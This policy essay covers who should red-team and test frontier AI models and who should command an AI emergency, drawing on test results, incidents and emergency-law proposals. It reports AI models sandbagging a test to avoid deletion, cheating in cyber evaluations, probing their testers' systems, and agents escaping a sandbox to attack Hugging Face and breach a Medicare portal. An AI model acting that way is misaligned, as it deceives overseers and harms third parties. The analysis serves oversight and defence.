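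Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

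The American government's reason was that it wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. This has some merit because a model that finds flaws in American networks is dangerous in anyone else's hands, and even an ally might leak it. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and delaying AISI's access gives British defenders less time to prepare.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by the next day AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

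A British law requiring developers to hand over their models might not have prevented the gap. American companies would have had to choose between obeying it and complying with a request from their own government, and most would probably have delayed their British release. Even if Parliament gives AISI rights against companies, only diplomacy can stop the White House from interfering with AISI's access to models.

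### A tester that has stopped publishing

CAISSI is in the same country as most of the developers, but it is less independent than AISI and has only about an eighth of AISI's budget, which Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* puts at around £66 million a year. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The head of its parent body, NIST, is now also its acting director.

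Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen, since a president who cares about the results has more reason to fund the tests and to interfere with them.

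CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which is more worrying than its reporting line. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The centre has no power to block a release, so publication was its main way of putting pressure on a developer. Now a company can ignore a finding it disagrees with, and no customer will know.

Testers with much larger budgets are also struggling. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of new releases and the rising cost of computing power are straining the people who evaluate frontier models. Zero Energy suggests that the cost of skilled labour is at least as serious a problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would have cost roughly $2,000 at the median price, but the network took five months to build, and AISI now has to build a harder one.

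### Red-teaming the government's own computers

Attacking a simulated network shows what a model can do. The UK has also used frontier models to search its own software for exploitable weaknesses. In a pilot described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan code their departments had already published. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them.

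They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. Some findings were critical, including one that would have let an outsider run their own code on a machine used to help maintain an important digital service. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The teams chose their own methods. One passed each block of code through six AI stages, each testing the previous stage's conclusions, and then had a person check the output. Others ran ordinary scanning software first, then used a model to work out how several small flaws might combine into an attack. The coordination centre concluded that this kind of structure mattered more than which frontier model a team used. This finding is encouraging for a government that may lose access to the newest model for six weeks.

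The models found possible flaws much faster than people could check them, so a badly planned scan could overwhelm a small security team with false alarms. Confirmed flaws then had to wait for repair like any others.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls the thousand or more weaknesses found in this pilot and a second one "potential" vulnerabilities. Other protections already covered some of those found in the first pilot. The total shows that the method works at scale, but not how much safer the government is, which depends on how many serious flaws remain.

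Ministers also say that the time taken to fix known weaknesses has fallen from 50 days to eight. Muncaster reports that Narayan credited the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service with helping to achieve this, so it is not a result of the AI pilots. It may still be the more valuable of the two achievements, since a flaw is most dangerous between the time someone could find it and the time someone repairs it. But eight days is slow compared with the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result, which was to patch within hours.

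Departments are well placed to red-team their own systems, with central help, because they know which services would hurt the public if they failed. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that the NCSC's director of operations described the new models as "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" inside government. AISI has done the same, spending two weeks looking for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform.

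Two things argue against leaving it entirely to departments. If a department chooses which systems to scan, it can leave out the old one that it is most embarrassed about. And the first pilot used public code, which officials had already cleared for anyone to read. The next phase will include closed code, and a department that sends closed code to a commercial model is trusting the model's owner with a guide to its own weak points. For the most sensitive systems, the NCSC or another cleared team should probably run the models on computers that the government controls. (Testing the AI that departments themselves use is a separate problem of oversight.)

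### Red-teaming the plans

The Cabinet Office set up a red team, the first dedicated team of its kind, for the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. The Government Office for Science supported the team. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" but has not published them.

A red team in this position can challenge a department's claims about what it can do. If a department says it can shelter thousands of people or restore a communications network, the team can ask where the staff would come from, whether another department is counting on the same staff, and when anyone last tried it. Covering all 23 response capabilities in one exercise should help to expose shared weaknesses that a review of one department would miss.

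A red team whose assessment starts from the government's existing planning assumptions probably could not challenge the scenarios. Before Covid-19, such a team might have found every weakness in the influenza plan without asking whether the next pandemic would be influenza. A team today could overlook loss of control over AI in the same way.

The team is also internal. People inside government can see classified plans and know which official to press, but they may later work for the department they are criticising. The independent panels the Cabinet Office has piloted should help with this, as long as their members are allowed to question the choice of scenario as well as the plan for it.

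In a similar exercise, officials have since 2024 assessed how ready local resilience forums are for emergencies such as cyberattacks, telecoms failures and disruption to electricity. The work has helped departments find gaps between national and local plans. A national red team can't find such gaps by reading national documents, because each plan may look sound on its own.

The simplest improvement would be to let the red team bring at least one scenario of its own each year. AISI's staff could supply the technical facts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a plan that allows a full day to assemble the right experts would often have failed before they met. Neither emergency planners nor AISI's testers are likely to know both the run time and the time needed to assemble the experts unless they work together.

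### Which tester has what it takes?

Most of the argument about who should red-team concerns models, because there the developers hold what everyone else needs.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Secrecy | Independence | Power to act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, from early in training | Best on its own models, weaker on secret weapons knowledge | Guards its trade secrets, but can also hide bad news | Low | High: it can delay, retrain or restrict the model |
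| Government institute | What developers and governments allow | High if it can pay for staff | Can publish, and can use some classified knowledge | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Can warn and publish, but not block |
| Intelligence agency | By agreement, though companies may find it hard to refuse | Strong on hacking and foreign threats, probably less so on alignment | Best protection for state secrets, little for the public to see | Good towards companies, but it may want the abilities for itself | Can alert ministers and defenders quickly |
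| Accredited private assessor | By contract, which the developer may be able to end | Varies, and sometimes very high | Bound by confidentiality | Depends mostly on who pays | Can refuse a certificate, if the law gives one any weight |

Nobody can replace the developer's own tests. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned the prime minister in a letter on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Outsiders who test a model just before launch are too late if the danger came from what it did inside the company. But developers also set their own limits for acceptable danger, and outsiders often can't verify whether they keep to them. A developer about to launch a model is also badly placed to judge an ambiguous test result, because it has a lot of money at stake.

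An intelligence agency has the strongest case for testing abilities when the test itself would reveal a state secret. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. This is defensible for hacking, because the agency knows what foreign attackers can already do. It is a poor arrangement for loss of control, where researchers outside government need to criticize the evidence. When a model finds a software flaw, an agency that breaks into foreign networks may also want to keep the flaw for its own use rather than let the software company fix it.

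Private assessors can be as good as any public body. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that failed on AISI's network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with the older model to 63% with the newer one on the easiest of its realistic hacking challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. These graded scores usefully supplement AISI's result, because someone who saw only Zero Energy might underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol and overestimate GPT-6 Astra.

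But developers can limit private evaluators' access or choose not to use them, as the Associated Press points out. Accreditation would help exclude incompetent assessors, though a company could still pick the most lenient competent one unless a public body chose the assessor or paid the fee.

A government institute is best suited to lead, mainly because it can bring the others together. Zero Energy already worked this way. A private firm helped to build the network, the NCSC reviewed the defences, and the tests covered OpenAI's models with their safeguards off. AISI then published a result that neither OpenAI nor an intelligence agency had an obvious reason to publicise. The result came too late to affect the release of either Astra model, but the NCSC told British organisations how to respond to it.

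The strongest objection to relying on a government institute is the example of CAISI. Such an institute is only as independent as the government allows, and a change of leadership can silence it within months. Two protections would require few resources. The law could require the institute to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, with secret details removed, so that failing to publish would break the law. Institutes in allied countries could also keep testing the same models, so that no single government could suppress a finding. The White House's request in September was damaging partly because it removed this second check when CAISI was no longer publishing. The case for publishing test results doesn't depend on whether the institute should also be able to block a release, which is a question about regulatory power.

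### What a test that finds nothing proves

A tester learns something definite about a model and a network when the model breaks in on all twelve attempts, but much less when it fails on all twelve.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all of *n* attempts is (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, so a tester who made twelve attempts would have a 54% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, those 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000. Even a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

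Making more attempts reduces this problem, and so does allowing more computing power for each one. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes both its measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. An institute that can't afford long runs will therefore tend to underestimate what models can do.

Red teams also benefit from persisting after early results suggest a system is safe. If CAISI's staff had stopped when the flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless, they would have reported that the product was secure. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one.

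More attempts don't help if the model hides what it can do. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a research group that studies deception in AI, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note stating that developers would delete models with high scores. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing set. Researchers staged that situation, so it doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests. But models can often tell when they are in a test. In one AISI trial, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

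Cheating can distort results in the opposite direction. AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, and may have undercounted it because its detector may miss some cases. AISI reports that in one test it had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. A tester who looked only at final scores could mistake cheating for hacking skill, or could record a failure and miss the most alarming thing the model did.

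A clean result is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to detect the danger. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 80% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. But if a model with the ability would recognise the test and hide the ability half the time, the test would reveal it only 40% of the time, and the same clean result would leave the chance at about 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often frontier models really hide abilities. As models become harder to monitor, the second case becomes more likely and harder to distinguish from the first.

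In their November letter, AISI's leaders said they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also stressed that they were highly uncertain about what would happen.

Testers should therefore publish a clean result with the number of attempts, the budget for each, the safeguards in place and how they checked for hidden abilities, and they should give it an expiry date. Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A test of a model goes out of date at least as fast, because the developer may change the model and attackers will keep finding better ways to use it.

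## Who should command in an AI emergency?

A government usually has some time to decide how to respond to a test result, but once a model is doing damage, someone has to decide within hours whether to disconnect a network, shut down a data centre or leave the problem to the company that built the model. Emergency services have long experience of making urgent decisions when several organisations share responsibility.

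### How command works in other emergencies

In 1970, wildfires burned across Southern California for nearly two weeks. Crews from many agencies arrived with incompatible radios and different names for the same equipment, and nobody was in charge of the whole effort. Fire services developed the Incident Command System in response, and American emergency agencies now use it for most kinds of disaster.

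One incident commander sets the objectives. Separate chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance, and each worker answers to one supervisor. The first qualified person on the scene takes command, however junior, so that work can start without waiting for a senior official. If the incident grows, that person hands over command with a briefing.

A single commander suits a fire in one town. But a large oil spill may involve the Coast Guard, several states and an oil company, each with legal duties it can't delegate, so they form a unified command. Their representatives agree on one set of objectives and one plan, which a single operations chief carries out. Each organisation keeps authority over its own staff.

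Oil spills are probably the closest parallel to AI emergencies, because the company that caused the emergency often has the best means of ending it. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, BP joined the unified command and did most of the work on the well, because the government had no equipment to close it. Federal officials could still give BP orders, and 11 days after the explosion the government put one admiral, Thad Allen, in charge of the national response. Even so, the well leaked for 87 days. Someone commanding the response to a runaway model might also have full authority over its developer but be unable to stop the model without the developer's engineers.

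The United States divides responsibility for cyber incidents by task. Under PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI pursues the attackers, and the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both. In a serious incident the agencies form a coordination group, but each keeps its own chain of command.

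This division makes sense when the attacker is a criminal gang abroad, which wouldn't obey an American order to stop, but it fits badly when an American company is testing the model that is attacking. The FBI can investigate the company and CISA can help the victim, but the directive doesn't give any of these agencies the power to make the company turn the model off.

### What a federated version would need

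Under federated command, each body commands in its own field under a common plan, and a central body coordinates them and can take over. Departments would therefore own their risks during an emergency as well as in planning. To use this model for AI, a government would have to settle four things in advance.

A government needs a named lead for each kind of AI crisis. The departments that already handle pandemics and power cuts could also lead when AI causes them, but the UK still has not publicly named a lead for a loss of control over AI.

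The plan also needs a trigger that an official can check without a debate, such as a developer being unable to confirm within two hours that it has stopped a model, or a model running on computers whose owner never agreed to host it. "The model is pursuing its own goals" is a poor trigger, because experts could argue about it for weeks.

The lead needs legal powers over the companies that can end the incident. These probably include ordering a developer to stop a model and keep its logs, ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer, and requiring the developer's engineers to answer questions. The last power imposes little burden, but without it the lead may have to give orders about a system that only the company understands.

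Finally, everyone has to know when the centre takes over. It might step in when the damage reaches a second department's sector, when the lead asks for help, or when the first attempt at containment fails. Without a rule, a department may be too proud to ask for help in time, or a nervous prime minister may take over a problem the department was already solving.

### No agreed threshold for an emergency

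Existing plans most clearly lack a trigger. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to a loss-of-control incident. They also found that developers' published safety policies had no consistent approach to escalating a risk.

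The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should open channels for employees who want to raise concerns, keep track of computing resources, and consider compulsory reporting. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly.

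RAND's division of labour sensibly leaves the first response largely to the developer, which can stop its own model in minutes when a ministry can't. But Somani and colleagues note that early warning depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. If the developer misses the problem or keeps quiet about it, the government may never start its part of the plan.

### Automatic circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

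Some incidents may move too fast for anyone to authorise a response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore divides loss of control into two types. In an accidental case, nobody and nothing is trying to defeat human control. For example, many AI agents might react to one another so quickly that they exhaust a power supply before people can intervene. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

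For accidents, he proposes circuit-breakers that cut a connection automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. Breaking the connection should end the accident, because nothing on the other side is adapting to the response.

An adversarial system may adapt, so Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise a series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials approving the costlier ones. Each measure would stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

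He sorts both types of response into three severity classes.

| Class | How far the response goes | Against an accident | Against an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the model |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting up national networks, controls on computing power | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, joint action with other countries |
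| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm to the public |

Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for the imminent loss of human control over the future, and would require very strong verification and approval at the highest political level. He also suggests that a protocol may be needed to start such a shutdown by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. That seems far too dangerous, because a war or an ordinary communications failure could also make leaders unreachable, and the protocol would then cause a catastrophe itself.

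The middle row of the table shows that accidents need a commander too. A regulator's shutdown order isn't automatic, so somebody has to issue it and take responsibility for it.

A larger difficulty is that officials won't know at first which type of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. The obvious response is to trip the milder circuit-breakers whatever the cause, and to escalate if the model gets past them. He thinks developers and governments could install such breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas severe measures need the kind of authorisation governments use for national security.

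His most useful point for a commander is that removing the threat is a separate step from containment and comes before anyone lifts the restrictions. Containment stops the damage, but a model may have left copies that restart when the network comes back. An official under pressure to reconnect hospitals and banks would find it very hard to wait until the threat is removed.

### China's four phases

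China already has a general emergency system that it is extending to AI. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
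2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that applies the same phases to generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

The law also puts a county government in charge of an emergency in its own area, and a higher level of government takes over if the emergency crosses a boundary or the county can't control it. Most countries have no equivalent rule for AI. But this rule depends on where an emergency happens, so it would work poorly for a model running on rented servers in four provinces. A higher authority would be responsible for such an incident from the start, and local officials might not know it was happening.

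Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make each frontier developer say in advance which safety measures it will adopt when a model reaches a given level of ability. These changes would strengthen the first two phases, but command matters most in the third, so even a country with a mature emergency system still has decisions to make about it.

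### The June order: a decision within a day

The US government has ordered one shutdown of frontier models so far, and it acted quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Rasser says a jailbreak warning from Amazon then set off about 24 hours of hurried discussion. On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received the government's letter at 5:21pm Washington time that day, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

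Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed the decision. His letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely legal basis for the order as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help to develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Lawyers dispute whether a foreigner who queries a model on an American server is receiving an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on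 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the order.

Accounts of how long the shutdown lasted differ by a day because they count to different events. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 26 June, after 14 days, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls.
- On 1 July, after 19 days, customers got Fable 5 back.

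Rasser dates the return of public access to 30 June, the day the government lifted the order.

Anthropic says every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It also says CAISI tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its evidence. But CAISI's parent department issued the order, so officials could have asked CAISI to check the claim before they acted, or at least within a few days.

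The order was also badly matched to the danger. An American criminal with a working jailbreak would not have needed a licence, and would have lost access only because Anthropic turned the models off for everybody. The commerce secretary could act within a day, but only by using a law written for a different purpose.

The episode did produce a possible trigger for future cases. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

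- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion. A government could adopt these criteria but should set the thresholds itself, because the companies that drafted the criteria would face the consequences of a high score.

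### Hugging Face: a private company ended the attack

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's own staff stopped them. Accounts disagree about when the attack began. Fortune (2026) reports that agents entered the company's servers on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, describes an attempt to escape the test environment that day and attacks on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

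| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Events leading to the breach begin during an internal OpenAI test |
| 9–13 July | Agents escape their test environment and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, having stopped it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI's investigators find evidence of the escape in their logs |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
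| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company connected its test to the break-in only after it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. By then Hugging Face had told the FBI about the attack, according to Tom's Hardware. For several days Hugging Face knew about the attack but not that OpenAI was behind it, although OpenAI's own logs contained that information.

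Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion on the company's own servers, which required no special power. OpenAI itself deactivated the unreleased prototype, restricted researchers' access to it and tightened internal controls, and a committee of its board oversaw the review. OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to do anything during the attack or in the days after it.

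That might have been acceptable, since Hugging Face coped and the damage was limited. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Under Gruetzemacher's scheme, a Class 0 response was enough. But the agents continued after Hugging Face was safe. On 19 July they identified a newly disclosed flaw in a machine underneath their own test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outside commander with the power to halt testing would have had good reason to do so that weekend.

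An automatic cutoff would probably have helped more than any commander. If the test environment had lost its connection as soon as an agent reached a machine it wasn't supposed to use, the attack might have ended before anyone outside OpenAI had to decide anything. OpenAI has since promised more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

The state's strongest response was a lawsuit, filed months later, that accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. In the complaint, California claims that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*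 reports.

Whoever takes charge in the next emergency will need to get information faster. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside researchers OpenAI let in agreed to study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. California could compel answers, but it did not serve its subpoena until 11 weeks after the attack ended.

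### The Medicare breach: nobody told the government

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal could not use whatever powers they had to respond. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

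The right remedy depends on when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, a legal duty to notify the affected government would have prevented most of the three-month delay. If it didn't, the duty would have achieved nothing until the company monitored its agents better. Naming an Australian incident commander would have made little difference in either case, because the delay came before anyone in Canberra could act.

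The three cases suggest that governments should worry at least as much about whether they will hear of an incident as about who commands the response. In June a warning reached the cabinet within about a day because a large company's chief executive could call the treasury secretary. A maintainer of a small software project who noticed a rogue agent would have no such contact.

### What developers must report

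The European Union and California both require reports of serious AI incidents, and New York is about to.

| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms | In force, and the AI Office can enforce it |
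| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code. A developer of the most capable models can decline to sign it, but must then find another way to meet the Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. Developers that sign must also estimate when their models will pass the highest risk level they have defined, which gives the authorities some time to plan.

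California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. A deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running, according to KQED. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state that waits for harm on that scale will learn about dangerous failures only after they cause disasters.

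Excluding tests makes no sense once a model has left the laboratory and broken into somebody else's computers, though it was understandable when lawmakers pictured a model misbehaving inside the laboratory. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law, so this may be one of the easier gaps to close.

Shorter reporting deadlines would be of limited help because a company may not discover an attack until after it ends. If all three laws had covered the July attack, and their clocks had started when OpenAI's investigators found the evidence on 18–19 July, reports would have been due on 21–22 July in New York (72 hours), 23–24 July in Europe (five days) and 2–3 August in California (15 days). Unless OpenAI had noticed the escape sooner, even New York's deadline would have fallen more than a week after the attack stopped on 13 July.

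Reports could still help officials prepare for the next incident, if the right people read them. In California, the public can't obtain them through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will publish a summary starting in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). An early warning would have helped Hugging Face's security team more than it would have helped the legislature, but none of the three deadlines covers when a developer must tell the victim.

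Companies also need to trust that an honest report won't be used against them unfairly. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In California, the number of incidents OpenAI admitted to investigators became part of the case against it. The attorney general can fairly object to a company that hid most of its incidents from the public, but other developers may conclude that it's safer not to count their own. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty. A similar compromise would suit AI near misses, with heavy penalties for concealment. The maximum penalty under California's law is a small sum for a frontier developer, at $1 million per violation according to the law firm O'Melveny.

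### Emergency powers and Cato's limits

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants Parliament to give the UK government the powers it lacks to intervene in an AI crisis. Ministers already have one very broad power, which is to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can use it if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, money or communications, but only if existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them.

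If a runaway model were shutting down the electricity supply, ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to order British data centres to switch off. The act is less suitable for a model that has escaped but so far harmed nobody. Ministers could argue that an emergency was about to occur, but they would be making that argument for the first time, in a hurry, about a technology that the act's drafters never considered. No government used these powers even during Covid-19. The strongest case for a new power is therefore for a narrow one that officials could use early, such as an order to stop a particular model or cut off a particular customer for a few days.

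The Cato Institute worries about the opposite failure, in which fear of AI leads officials to claim emergency powers when there is no emergency. It writes about American state governors, whose emergency laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A declaration can let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. Cato announces four reforms and numbers three of them, but the third covers two limits, so the full set is:

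- an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved
- approval by the legislature within a short period, perhaps 14 days
- a fixed duration, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal
- a restricted scope, which leaves out the most sweeping powers

Cato wants these limits in law before anyone needs the powers, because several states rewrote their rules only after governors had used such powers against Covid-19. In 2021, for instance, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The June export-control order would have met none of Cato's limits. It rested on no published independent finding, needed no vote, had no announced end date and applied to foreigners worldwide.

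Most of this is compatible with what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants. A power to stop one model for a few days, on AISI's technical advice and with a vote in Parliament within a week, would meet most of Cato's conditions. It would also have been more useful than the export-control letter. AISI is independent of the developers, as Cato asks, but not of the Cabinet Office. Since the Cabinet Office might be the department asking to use the power, a second official from outside it should probably have to agree.

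In a fast incident, the legislature's vote would do less than Cato hopes. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, so a vote on the fourteenth could only have reviewed it after it was over. In the first hours, protection would have to come from keeping the power narrow and requiring written reasons that a court could examine later.

The two sides disagree about how an emergency should end. Gruetzemacher wants restrictions to stay until officials have verified that the threat is gone, while Cato wants them to expire unless someone produces new evidence. A model that has hidden copies of itself and become inactive would leave no new evidence. But a government could use the lack of evidence as a reason to keep its powers forever. Letting officials renew an order by listing the machines they haven't yet checked could satisfy both sides. The list should get shorter with each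 renewal, and legislators could see if it didn't.

On 12 October 2026 the UK Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were helping to plan the country's response to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office thinks these incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. It will also look at how to identify and report near misses, and may strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control.

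The announcement doesn't name a commander, a trigger or a power to stop a developer's model. It leaves the details to Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services. Many of the models a British official might need to stop run in American data centres, where a British order would not apply. The new plan should therefore name the person in Washington and the person at each developer whom the duty officer would call.

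## Can a government's own AI be independently overseen?

Officials may one day need to shut down some of the government's own AI. By April 2026, US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, about twice the 1,757 they reported for 2024, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Government Executive (2026) reports that 445 uses were high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of these.

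The count leaves out much of the AI that could do the most damage. The inventory is run by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and in the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department doesn't have to list individual uses either, although its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that it had 378 in February 2026. The Justice Department withheld some information from its list, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The FBI listed 50 uses, nine of them high-impact, including facial recognition.

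Many of the listed uses are chatbots and tools for summarising text, which are a long way from AGI. But agencies are buying more capable models every year, and today's auditors will have to oversee them under today's rules.

### What memorandum M-25-21 requires

The main rules for civilian agencies are in M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, deciding benefit claims and controlling vehicles that could injure people. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

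For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deploying it
2. write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data and likely effects on the public
3. monitor its performance and any harm it does
4. train the people who operate it
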